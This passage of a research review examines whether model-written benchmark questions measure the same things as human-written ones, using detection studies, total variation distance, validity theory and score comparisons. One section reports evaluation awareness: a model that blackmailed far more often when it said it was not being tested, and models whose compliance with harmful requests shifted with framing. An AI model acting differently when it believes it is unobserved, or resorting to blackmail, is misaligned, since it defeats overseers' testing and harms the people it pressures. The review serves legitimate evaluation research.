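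Some of these differences come from the writers' instructions rather than from whether a person or a model wrote the questions. HotpotQA's crowd workers had to write questions that combine several facts, and trivia questions are supposed to have short answers. The models had no such instructions. Two rewordings of the prompt hardly changed the mix of question types, but a prompt that asked for trivia would presumably have changed it a lot. The answer lengths also aren't strictly comparable, because the human-written sets come with stored answers, while a model wrote and then shortened the answers for the model-written sets.

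*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) went further and measured how much such plain features explain the separation between two sets of questions. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can find obscure facts on Korean websites. Native speakers wrote 300 of its questions and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 100. A classifier that used only embeddings separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.89. This is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen model-written question as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

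Length alone gave 0.79, because the model's questions averaged 248 characters and the human ones 174. Subject category alone gave 0.78, because a third of the model's questions were about science, IT and academia, compared with 7% of the human ones. Length, category and question format together gave 0.83, so most of what the embeddings detected was probably length and subject. A benchmark builder can correct these differences by specifying length and subject in advance, much as the topic instructions did for the risk questions.

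These differences can affect scores. *KNIGHT* (2026), which describes a system for generating multiple-choice questions, cites three earlier studies in which language models did worse on longer questions. A set with few long questions may therefore inflate models' scores. A set that stays close to a model's training text may also inflate scores, and ChatGPT's questions may have stayed close to its training text in the course that Witsken and colleagues studied.

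Model-written questions can also lack variety. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) compared crowdsourced questions about a product with questions written by two language models. The models' questions were more alike, and some of the crowdsourced questions were unlike any that either model wrote. If a model being tested fails one question, it is likely to fail close variants too, so a thousand similar questions measure ability less precisely than a thousand varied ones.

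### Requiring a set to pass four tests

If readers miss so much, their judgment alone can't show that two sets of questions are alike. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) proposed four tests, all of which a new set must pass. They wanted to know whether TruthfulQA, a public benchmark of common misconceptions, had influenced the models' development and so inflated their scores. To find out, they needed unpublished questions of the same kind, which they called a retro-holdout. Models might score lower on the new questions simply because those were harder, so Haimes and colleagues first had to show that the two sets matched.

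Haimes and colleagues used no language models at any stage of writing the new questions, because they wanted publication to be the only difference between the sets and feared that a model would introduce its own biases. Their work therefore provides a way to check model-written questions, but it isn't evidence that such questions would pass.

The new questions cover part of TruthfulQA's misconceptions category, and they passed all four tests:

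- **Difficulty.** Three models from before TruthfulQA's release answered both sets. Their scores differed by 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points, none of them significant.
- **Similarity of embeddings.** Haimes and colleagues calculated how alike the questions within each set were, then shuffled questions between the sets at random. About 6.7% of shuffles gave a result as extreme as the real one, just above the 5% cutoff.
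- **A trained classifier.** BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned from four-fifths of the questions and sorted the rest. It was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- **People.** 23 crowd workers studied ten labelled questions from each set. They then saw three unlabelled questions at a time, two from TruthfulQA and one new, and picked the new one. They were right in 31.3% of 230 trials, where guessing would give 33.3%.

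The first three tests can detect differences that the fourth can't. A classifier can combine faint cues that no reader would act on. Similarity between questions can be measured only across the whole set, and difficulty only by having someone answer them.

If the trials in the human test were independent, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 25% to 37%. In the earlier signal-detection example, a judge who gets 37% right when choosing among three questions would get about 53% right on single ones. So the test rules out more than a slight ability in the average crowd worker, even after they have studied labelled examples.

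Two of the other results are less reassuring. The classifier's reported p-value of 0.47 is about what a test on 120 questions would give. If that was the sample size, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 45% to 63%, and the test would have missed a true accuracy of 60% nearly half the time. The questions only narrowly passed the embedding test. Both tests also get easier to pass as a set gets smaller, so a builder can improve the chance of passing by writing fewer questions.

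Another weakness of the difficulty test is that equal scores from weak models can't show that the sets are equally hard for strong ones. Haimes and colleagues illustrate this with a schoolchild who takes two exams, one on school mathematics up to the final year and another that replaces the upper years with university material. The child will score about the same on both, because the hard questions are out of reach either way. Models from before TruthfulQA's release are limited in the same way. The weakness remains even though Haimes and colleagues tried to compensate by giving these models worked examples and letting them choose several answers.

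Passing also means less after repeated attempts. Haimes and colleagues advise builders to revise and retest the set until it passes, using software that highlights the words that distinguish it from the original. This probably makes the sets more alike, but it also means the builder has edited the questions to pass those particular tests, so an independent test would be more convincing. Haimes and colleagues also warn that a set could pass all four tests and no longer measure what the original did.

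They also applied their tests to 50 published questions from GSM1k, which human annotators wrote to imitate GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The sample failed the embedding test, and BERT distinguished it from GSM8K slightly but significantly better than chance. Software can therefore separate two human-written sets. When it separates a model-written set from a human-written one, part of the reason may be that different authors worked from different instructions. To attribute the difference to the model, a researcher would also need to know how well the same classifier separates two human-written sets.

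Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models on the new questions, and some scored as much as 16 points lower than on the originals. GPT-4 scored 11.1 points lower. These gaps are well above the 1.3-point difference for GPT-NeoX, the older model with the most precise result (±2.8 points). But if the new questions are harder in ways that show up only in strong models' scores, that difficulty explains some of the apparent inflation.

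### Whether the tested model notices

The most important reader of a behavioural test is the model being tested. A question about power-seeking is meant to show what a model would do in real use, which it can't do if the model recognises the test and answers differently. In an Anthropic experiment that gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to commit blackmail, the model did so in 6% of the cases where it said it was being evaluated and 54% of those where it said it wasn't.

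*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. It showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model in each company's family did best, so later models may well do better. However, a model that recognises a test when asked might never check for one unprompted, and a model could also hide that it recognises one.

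Several researchers have looked for test recognition inside models using probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity rather than its words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, reports that the signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models.

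But a probe may detect only that a prompt looks like a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe the usual way, on benchmark questions and real user prompts, then had a model rewrite real prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, mislabelled 7.2% of the rewritten prompts and identified every conversational test prompt. However, the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, which the second probe may have learned to recognise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) raises a similar doubt about published results, because a probe built to carry no information about evaluation still recovers much of each score.

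Format also partly explains models' answers when they are asked whether a prompt is an evaluation. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models, and the best had an AUROC of 0.71. On prompts that varied purpose and format separately, the best AUROC was 0.62, and several models that had done well fell to about chance.

All these experiments compare tests with real use, not human-written tests with model-written ones. Devbunova's benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which people wrote, so a test can be recognised even when its questions are human-written. Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence on authorship. Among transcripts of real use, the model that wrote the assistant's replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like a transcript seemed, and transcripts with Claude's replies seemed the most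 real. This finding is about replies, not questions, but it suggests that a generator's style could make a test easier or harder to recognise. An experiment could test this by keeping the format fixed and changing only who wrote the questions.

Small differences in framing can change a model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and found that they complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. These two additions imply opposite things about whether the model is being tested, so the models weren't simply behaving better under observation. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. If a generator's scenarios sound slightly more hypothetical than a person's,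 the two sets could give different results for the same model, even if human readers notice no difference.

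## What a failure to tell two sets apart can prove

Premise 2 of the defence is that items people cannot tell apart do not differ in ways that matter for measurement. One version of this premise is a theorem, but it assumes the best possible judge, and no experiment has used one.

### The distance between two sources

Think of the human writers and the generator as two sources, each of which produces every possible item x with some probability: P(x) for the human writers and Q(x) for the generator. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any group of items. Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, gives the definition in two equivalent forms:

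TV = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here A is a group of items, and the sum runs over all possible items. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same item.

Suppose pump questions come in three kinds, and questions of the same kind are interchangeable:

| Kind of question | Human writers | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 50% | 40% |
| Recall | 30% | 45% |
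| Fault diagnosis | 20% | 15% |

The gaps are 10, 15 and 5 points. Half their sum is 15 points, so TV is 0.15. The gap for recall questions alone equals this distance, since they make up 45% of the generator's output and 30% of the human writers'.

P and Q describe all the questions each source might write, and a finished set is only a sample of them. A model that gets about 70% of questions right could, by chance alone, score up to nine points higher on one sample of 200 questions than on another from the same source.

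### Two limits

A judge sees one item, which is equally likely to come from either source, and must name the source. Let A be the group of items that the judge calls model-written. The judge is right about a fraction Q(A) of the generator's items and 1 − P(A) of the human ones, so

accuracy = ½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ (1 + Q(A) − P(A)) ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

The best possible judge reaches this limit by answering "model" whenever Q(x) is greater than P(x). In the pump example, this judge answers "model" for recall questions and "human" for the rest, and is right 57.5% of the time.

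TV also limits how far scores can differ. Let s(x) be a test-taker's probability of answering item x correctly, which lies between 0 and 1. The test-taker's average score on the generator's items minus that on the human ones is

Σ s(x) (Q(x) − P(x)) ≤ TV

The sum is largest when s(x) is 1 wherever Q(x) exceeds P(x) and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals TV. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction. Han (2021) lists this maximum as another way to define TV in *Lecture 3*. A test-taker who gets every recall question right and every other question wrong scores 30% on the human writers' pump questions and 45% on the generator's, a gap of exactly 15 points.

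This can also be seen without algebra. *Lecture 2* (2025), notes for a University of Washington course, proves that items from two sources can be paired so that the share of pairs that differ is exactly TV. If TV is 0.02, then 98 of every 100 pairs consist of the same item twice, and a test-taker has the same chance of getting each copy right. The other two pairs can make the average scores on the two sets differ by at most two percentage points.

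Together, the limits make premise 2 precise. To guarantee from TV alone that average scores agree within two points, a builder needs a TV of at most 0.02, which means the best possible judge is right at most 51% of the time. For five points, the figure is 52.5%. The guarantee is strong because it covers every test-taker, including models not yet built.

### Why real judges can't provide the guarantee

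If a real judge is right with probability a, the best possible judge does at least as well, so TV is at least 2a − 1. This is only a lower limit, so a judge who is right 50% of the time shows only that TV is at least zero. Golub and colleagues' students were right 50.9% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.018. The researchers' classifier was right on 67–70% of the same problems, which implies at least 0.33 to 0.40. Both results can be true, but someone who saw only the students' result might have thought the sources were nearly identical.

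The best possible judge knows how often each source produces each item, and people do worse partly because they don't. A reader who sees a recall question about pumps doesn't know that the generator writes such questions 50% more often than people do, and can't learn this from the question alone.

Experimenters also often show judges only part of each item. Canonne explains that processing the items from both sources in the same way can never increase TV, a result called the data processing inequality. Hiding part of each item is one such process, and it can easily reduce TV. Suppose a generator writes the same questions as people but gets one answer key in ten wrong, while people get every key right. If judges see only the questions, TV is 0 and no judge can beat chance. But TV for the full items, including the keys, is 0.10, and a model that answers everything correctly scores 100% on the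 human-written set and 90% on the generated one.

(The same result applies to the rewriting in the game-theory experiment. Gemini could not have moved the two sources further apart, though it could have turned a difference in content into a difference in word count, which is easier to measure.)

Any gap in scores between two sets of questions can be used to tell them apart, whether or not readers can. In the 2026 Bonn study, students scored 29 points higher on GPT-4o's questions than on the lecturer's. Someone who labelled a question "GPT-4o" whenever a randomly chosen student got it right, and "lecturer" otherwise, would be correct 64.5% of the time on those questions.

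In practice, a researcher can't collect enough data to prove that TV is small. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) discusses a standard result about data with n yes-or-no features. Testing whether every combination of features is equally likely takes a number of samples proportional to 2^(n/2), which for 60 features is on the order of a billion items. For continuous data, no finite number of samples is enough without further assumptions.

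Bun and colleagues propose a weaker test. They fix a limited class of judges and define the "fooling distance" as the largest gap between the two sets that any judge in the class can find. Researchers can estimate this distance from a reasonable sample if the class isn't too flexible. When the judges are people reading questions, the distance doesn't limit how much a model's scores on the two sets can differ. It does if the class includes the rule "this model answers the item correctly", but only for that model.

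The simplest way to apply such a rule is to test the model on both kinds of item. If it gets about 70% right, roughly 4,000 independent items of each kind are enough to estimate the gap between its two scores to within two percentage points. Estimating a judge's accuracy to within one point takes about 9,600 independent judgments, which still don't measure the gap in the model's scores.

### Addition and spelling

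One set of addition problems has questions like 52 + 34, and another has questions like 57 + 38. Someone who glances at them sees pairs of two-digit numbers and can't tell which set a question came from. But every question in the second set, and none in the first, requires carrying a ten. A pupil who hasn't learned to carry may score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. The theorem still holds, because a judge who added the last digits instead of glancing would sort every question correctly.

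Now take a set of word problems about litres of grey paint and change the spelling to liters of gray paint. If every problem contains such a word, a reader can sort all of them at once, and TV is 1, its maximum. A pupil who knows both spellings has the same chance of answering either version correctly, so the scores measure the same arithmetic. (In a spelling test, of course, the change would matter a great deal.)

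People's inability to tell two sets of questions apart is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the sets to measure equally. The same is true of a classifier's inability. A classifier separated the two kinds of risk question with 99% accuracy, which would have been harmless if it had detected only layout that no tested model responded to. The difference was worrying because the models' scores differed too.

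### What no single item shows

Judges in these experiments usually see one item at a time, but a benchmark is a set of items. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) argued that software would struggle to detect machine text, since even the best detector's AUROC stays below 0.7 when the total variation distance between human and machine text is below 0.2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) pointed out that the total variation distance between whole batches of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow.

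Suppose 2% of a generator's questions contain a phrase that people never use, and the sources are otherwise identical. The best judge of single questions is right 51% of the time. A batch of 100 generated questions contains the phrase at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, so a judge who looks for it identifies a batch's source about 93% of the time. The average scores on the two sources still can't differ by more than two points, because an average depends only on how often each item occurs. Telling two sets apart is therefore weak evidence that their average scores differ.

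But a set's average can be right while its precision is poor. A generator might write each kind of question at the right rate but in clusters, such as ten versions of the question about sandy water. A model will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. Software that removes near-duplicates may miss them if they are worded differently.

The loss of information is easy to calculate. Let v be the variance of the score on one item, m the number of items in a cluster and ρ the correlation between scores on two items in the same cluster. The variance of a cluster's total score is

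mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the m items in a cluster were independent, each with variance v, the variance of their total score would be mv. A correlation of ρ between items multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Kish. With clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A benchmark of 1,000 such items carries about as much information as 270 independent ones (1,000 / 3.7). For a model that scores 70%, the 95% margin of error grows from 2.8 points to 5.5.

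Large clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is weak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which discusses prompts built from templates, calculates that clusters of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as a single observation.

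People write clustered items too. Several well-known reading tests ask many questions about each passage, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows how to correct the margin of error for this clustering. The correction requires knowing which items belong together, which is obvious when questions share a passage but harder to see when a generator repeats an idea hundreds of items later.

Narrow coverage also shifts the average. Bean and colleagues distinguish face validity, whether a test looks right, from content validity, whether it covers every important part of the subject. Someone reading one question at a time can judge only face validity. In *K-BrowseComp*, the model's questions were much more often about science, IT and academia than the human ones. A judge who knew how common these topics were in each set could use that difference alone to classify about 63% of questions correctly in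 an equal mix, but a question about science isn't suspicious in itself.

A set may also contain too few hard questions. Suppose 10% of human-written questions are hard, compared with 2% of a generator's. Model A correctly answers all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, while model B also gets half the hard ones right. They score 90% and 95% on the human-written set but 98% and 99% on the generator's, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to one. A reviewer could be right to approve each easy question and still not notice that the set has too few hard ones.

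### What evidence a score needs

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), agrees with NCME that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. He points out that irrelevant factors can make a test too hard, but also too easy, for instance when the format gives away answers or when some test-takers already know the passage.

Messick divides the evidence for a score's meaning into six aspects. The table applies them to the pump benchmark.

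| Aspect | Evidence the builder could collect |
|---|---|
| Content | Engineers compare the questions with a list of what pump maintenance involves |
| Substantive | Models' working shows that they calculate the answer and don't pick it from clues in the options |
| Structural | The scoring fits the skill, for example by not letting good recall hide an inability to diagnose faults |
| Generalizability | Models get similar scores on new questions and on other occasions |
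| External | Scores go with success at real repairs more than with, say, general fluency |
| Consequential | Choosing a model by its score has the intended effects and no harmful ones caused by flaws in the test |

An origin-guessing experiment provides a little evidence for the first row, because judges might notice badly written questions, and almost none for the other rows. Messick thinks that no single kind of evidence is enough, and that none is indispensable if the rest makes a convincing case. A builder with good evidence of the other kinds can therefore skip the origin-guessing experiment.

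Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, suggests that test builders decide which evidence to collect by writing out the inferences and assumptions that lead from a test-taker's answers to the conclusion, then checking whether each is plausible. Suppose the conclusion is that a model that scores 85% can safely advise maintenance staff. This assumes that the answer key is correct, the 200 questions represent pump maintenance, the model handles questions from staff as well as it handles multiple choice, and 85% is good enough. It doesn't assume that an engineer, rather than GPT-4o, wrote the questions.

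Guessing who wrote the questions could matter indirectly for validity. Suppose a human-written set already has evidence for all four assumptions. If the best possible judge could not tell the new questions from the old, every model's expected score would be nearly the same on both sets, and the evidence could apply to the new set too. Real judges can't establish that the best possible judge would fail, so the builder has to test the assumptions again for the new set, or at least compare scores on the two sets directly.

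Kane's approach is also limited, because a written argument helps only with the assumptions that somebody thought to include. In his example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, Kane examined seven assumptions. Messick points out that Kane had not examined whether a single total score was appropriate. A student could make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another and be placed in the wrong course.

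*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that this approach is also inadequate for complex capabilities such as reasoning, because testing them requires a theory of how they relate to other capabilities and to observable behaviour. The pump benchmark may not need such a theory, but a benchmark of "general intelligence" does, whether a model or people wrote it.

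### Whether origin should count

Defenders of model-written questions can fairly reply that human judgment rules out gross defects. Suppose 30% of a generator's questions were visibly broken and none of the human ones were. A judge shown equal numbers of each who answered "model" for every broken question and "human" for the rest would be right 65% of the time. Golub and colleagues similarly note that even individual judges could have detected trivial or confusing solutions in their study. The interval for their judges' average accuracy ended at about 53%, so up to about 6% of the model's questions could still have been visibly broken.

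This reply holds only if judges attribute flawed questions to the model, and they may attribute them to human error instead. Asking reviewers "Is anything wrong with this question?" tests for visible defects more directly, and it works even when both sources have the same number of defects.

Another reply is that human-written sets are a poor standard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists contamination, gaming and annotator error among the problems of existing benchmarks. If 5% of the marked answers in a human-written set are wrong and a new set has no such errors, that difference makes the new set better. Human authorship also doesn't show what a set's scores measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) uses health records to check whether doing well on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, reflects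 an ability to use medical knowledge in practice.

All this is a good reason not to reject a set merely because software can distinguish it from a human-written one. But it also undermines the original defence, which relies on premise 3, that the human-written items are a sound measure. A builder can't consistently treat the human-written set as the standard when people fail to tell the two sets apart, then dismiss it as the standard when a classifier succeeds.

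The most serious reply is that origin shouldn't matter, because a question with a correct key, suitable difficulty and good discrimination is good whoever wrote it. Isley and colleagues took a similar approach, evaluating their AI-written exams by how students performed on them. The reply is right in principle, because if a benchmark's builder had checked everything that affects what the scores mean, learning who wrote the questions would add nothing.

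Builders never check everything, though, and a question's origin is evidence about whatever they missed. Suppose one source gets 2% of its answer keys wrong and another gets 10% wrong, and that a check catches 80% of wrong keys from either and never rejects a correct one. Among the questions that pass, 0.4% from the first source and 2.2% from the second still have a wrong key. A question from the second source is therefore about five times as likely to have a wrong key, even though it passed the same check and may look just as good. If the check caught every wrong key, knowing the origin would not help predict which keys are wrong.

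The language model could be the more careful source in this example. Knowing a question's source is useful because different sources make different mistakes, and this also applies to two human writers or two versions of a generator. If a builder later finds that a generator failed to account for the sand in one pump question, a record of each question's source also helps the builder choose which others to recheck first.

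## Model scores and rankings on human-written and model-written benchmarks

The most direct way to check whether a model-written benchmark can replace a human-written one is to give both to the same models. The score gaps described earlier, for Auto-Arena and for the risk questions, each come from only two models. Researchers have run larger comparisons on reading comprehension, general knowledge and document search, and in most of them models score higher on the model-written questions. The comparisons agree less on whether the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, partly because researchers chose different models and averaged scores to different extents.

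### Two reading tests, written again by a model

Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, following the same guidelines as the crowd workers who wrote the originals. Both tests use passages from Wikipedia. CondaQA is about negation. One of its passages describes a college song that people rarely hear today, and the question is whether, if the composer had copyrighted the song, his estate would now be earning noticeable royalties. DROP is about quantities, such as how much more one painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008.

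Each test also has edited items, which make it harder to succeed by luck. CondaQA asks the same question about four versions of a passage: the original, a paraphrase, one in which the negation applies to something else, and one without the negation. A model passes the set only if it answers correctly for all four. DROP pairs some questions with a version that needs an extra arithmetic step.

The instructions that crowd workers had followed worked poorly as prompts. One researcher checked 16 generated items for each promising prompt, and only 25% of the first CondaQA questions from a question-only prompt were valid. A new prompt that guided GPT-4 Turbo through identifying what was negated and what the negation implied raised this to 37.5%. The figure rose to 68.7% when the model wrote eight candidates per passage and filtered them, and to 81.2% with another filter to remove questions that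 merely restated the negation.

For DROP, validity was 62.5% with the crowd workers' instructions, fell to 25% with a new prompt and reached 100% after four more revisions. One revision gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of nine kinds of numerical reasoning. A similar list for CondaQA cut validity from 81.2% to 37.5%, so a prompt that works for one benchmark may fail on another.

In larger samples, 72.8% of 114 CondaQA questions and 88.7% of about 100 DROP questions were valid. Some decline from the 16-item results was likely, because a prompt that does best on 16 items has probably scored above its true rate by chance. A prompt with a true rate of 88.7% produces 16 valid items out of 16 about one time in seven.

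### What the researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then recruited 16 researchers and doctoral students in natural language processing, the people who typically build such tests. They asked these participants to imagine designing a benchmark and to choose which of two items, one model-written and one human-written, better met the specification.

The recruits preferred the generated CondaQA question 11 times and the human-written one 10 times, with 10 ties. For DROP, they preferred the generated question 8 times and the human-written one 6 times, with 18 ties. They also preferred the generated paraphrases by 10 to 6, but preferred the human-written versions of DROP's harder questions by 11 to 6.

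The preference is stronger, 15 to 4, among the question pairs where both the recruit and one of the study's authors considered the generated question valid. However, that comparison filters out invalid questions only from the generated set. The recruits considered only 58% of the human-written CondaQA questions valid, compared with 65% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues explain that crowd workers interpreted the guidelines loosely and sometimes added flourishes, which stood out beside items that followed the guidelines closely.

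They conclude that the differences between the two kinds of data "may be imperceptible to researchers inspecting the data". This is an inference, because they asked which item was better, not who wrote it or which would be harder for a model. They also suggest that the recruits favoured generated edits because these were simpler. If so, the recruits did notice something related to difficulty and counted it in the items' favour. The experiment does show that experts can approve of a question without noticing, or without minding, that it is easy.

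### What the models scored

Before testing any models, Gill and colleagues kept only items that one of them considered valid. They then paid 59 people to answer these and dropped any question on which fewer than two of three people agreed. This left 59 generated CondaQA questions and 66 generated DROP questions. Dropping disputed questions may also have removed some that were merely hard. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, so checking the answers can cost far more than generating the questions.

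Their latest analysis covers seven models, and the generated sets were easier for most of them. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were exceptions on CondaQA. An earlier version of the paper gives these scores for five models (DROP's scoring gives partial credit for overlapping words):

| Model | CondaQA, human / generated | DROP, human / generated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
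| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place to first, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is −0.3. The reversal is even bigger on the four-passage bundles. Llama passed about 22 of 43 human-written bundles and o3-mini passed 18, but on 44 generated bundles, Llama passed 16 and o3-mini passed 23. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated sets cannot reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

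The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The best and worst of the five models are only about five questions apart on the generated CondaQA set. That set has 59 questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of questions alone, while the standard deviation of the five scores is only 3 points. The models might also have ranked differently on a second set of human-written questions of the same size. Even the average rise of 7 points could be due to chance.

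On DROP, by contrast, the five models rank in the same order on both sets but score 17 to 24 points higher on the generated one. That gap is too large to be due to chance, though the human-written questions in the comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them, 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 questions from the original DROP test, and 84.8 on the generated set. So for GPT-4o, the generated questions were about as hard as DROP in general.

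The difference may come from how Gill and colleagues chose the human-written questions. They needed questions for which other researchers had already written a version with an extra step, and these may not be typical. They considered whether numerical answers, which earn no partial credit, made the human-written set harder, but the generated set had more of them (97% against 77%). Both sets used the same passages, so the generated questions were easier than these human-written ones, but they may not have been easier than the questions crowd workers usually wrote.

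### Keeping the order and losing the level

The DROP results combine perfect rank agreement with very different scores. Whether this matters depends on what the scores are for. Suppose four models take a human-written pump test and a generated one, each with 200 questions:

| Model | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 98% |
| B | 60% | 97% |
| C | 50% | 96% |
| D | 40% | 50% |

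Both tests rank the four models in the same order (Spearman's correlation is 1), so someone who only wants the best model would choose A with either test. But a factory that requires a score of 90% before a model may advise its staff would reject all four using the human-written test and accept three using the generated one.

When a generated test changes models' scores, it can also make their ranking less reliable. Models A, B and C are ten points (20 questions) apart on the human-written test but one point (two questions) apart on the generated test, so another 200 questions from the same generator could easily put C first.

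Some studies also report Pearson's correlation between scores, which measures how closely the points on a graph of one score against the other fit a straight line. Here it is 0.80. Unlike the rank correlation, it reflects the bunching at the top, but neither measures whether models score higher on one test than the other. If every model scored exactly 20 points more on the generated test, Pearson's correlation would be 1.

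### Benchmarks generated from documents

The best-known favourable result comes from *YourBench*, whose builders used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to replicate seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each replica took less than five minutes and cost less than two dollars. They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on both versions and found a Spearman correlation of 1.00 between the models' average scores. (They mention seven data points for this figure but list eight models.)

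The correlation was perfect partly by luck, because Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B scored less than half a point apart on the generated questions. If they had swapped places, the correlation would still have been 0.98. A more important reason for the high correlation is that the models differed widely in ability. On the original MMLU social science questions, for example, Llama 2 7B scored 58% and Llama 3 70B scored 92%.

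When all 56 combinations of model and subject are compared individually, the rank correlation is only 0.30. Within each subject, the rank correlations from the published scores are much higher, at 0.81 for astronomy, 0.88 for social science, 0.92 for virology and 0.93 for world religions. The overall figure is low mainly because the replicas changed the relative difficulty of the subjects. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, scored 91% in social science and 56% in virology on the original questions, but 52% and 65% on the generated ones. The replicas therefore rank models well but are misleading about which subject a model is better at.

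Models' overall averages were lower on the generated questions, which the builders describe as consistently harder. But most models did better on the generated questions in virology, nutrition and anatomy. Llama 2 70B scored 76% on the generated anatomy questions and 56% on the originals.

It is also unclear why the hard replicas are hard. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the generated questions and between 80% and 92% on the originals. Models of such different strength may all score near 50% because many of the questions they miss have wrong keys or can't be answered without the source page. *BenchBench* (2026), which has language models design whole benchmarks, gives some support to this explanation. It found that designers with more broken items tended to produce items that discriminated less (r = −0.62), and it concludes that many sets look hard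 because their items are invalid or ambiguous.

*YourBench* reports that about 85% of generated questions are valid. This figure comes from about 2,000 questions generated from the builders' collection of recent documents, not from the MMLU replicas. Twenty annotators checked the questions and counted one as valid if it was clear, sensible and answerable from its source. The figure is an average across many generators, and the best, o3-mini, reached 96%.

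A larger study found slightly lower rank agreement. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write new questions about 100 passages from each of 12 existing question-answering datasets. Thirteen models then answered both the original and the new questions. For multiple-choice questions pooled from five generators, the rank correlation averaged 0.91 across the datasets. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.97. The correlation between accuracies was 0.74, with a separate point for each model on each dataset.

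Pooling the generators hides large differences between them. Rank correlation for multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.25 with Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 with Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini is a strong generator, but it wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, and the correlation between accuracies fell to 0.28. The rank correlation was still 0.75, much as in the pump example, where the order stays the same although the scores are close together.

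The pooled figure also fell to 0.61 for open-ended questions, which another model grades. Gemma 3 27B, the best single generator for that format, reached 0.85. A benchmark builder could use such results to choose a generator, but would first have to test several against human-written questions.

Majurski and Matuszek noticed that models tended to overperform on the sets with the longest questions. They think the extra detail gives the answer away or at least points the model towards it. In Gill and colleagues' study, by contrast, the human-written CondaQA questions were longer than the generated ones and apparently harder. Extra length can add either a hint or a complication, so matching the average length of two sets won't make them equally difficult.

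In 11 of the 12 datasets in this comparison, Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and supplied missing multiple-choice options. Having a language model produce the final wording of both sets may have made them more alike. Llama 4 Maverick was also the best generator of multiple-choice questions, but Majurski and Matuszek report that rewriting the human-written questions with two other models changed the results very little.

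The researchers also replicated six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by generating questions from free textbooks. The original questions had no source passages, so the generator could not draw on them. Between the original and generated questions, the correlation was 0.83 for model rankings and 0.78 for accuracies. The researchers then read 120 of the generated questions and found that 111 were well formed with a correct answer. One of the failures asked how "the text" described the coating on the Statue of Liberty.

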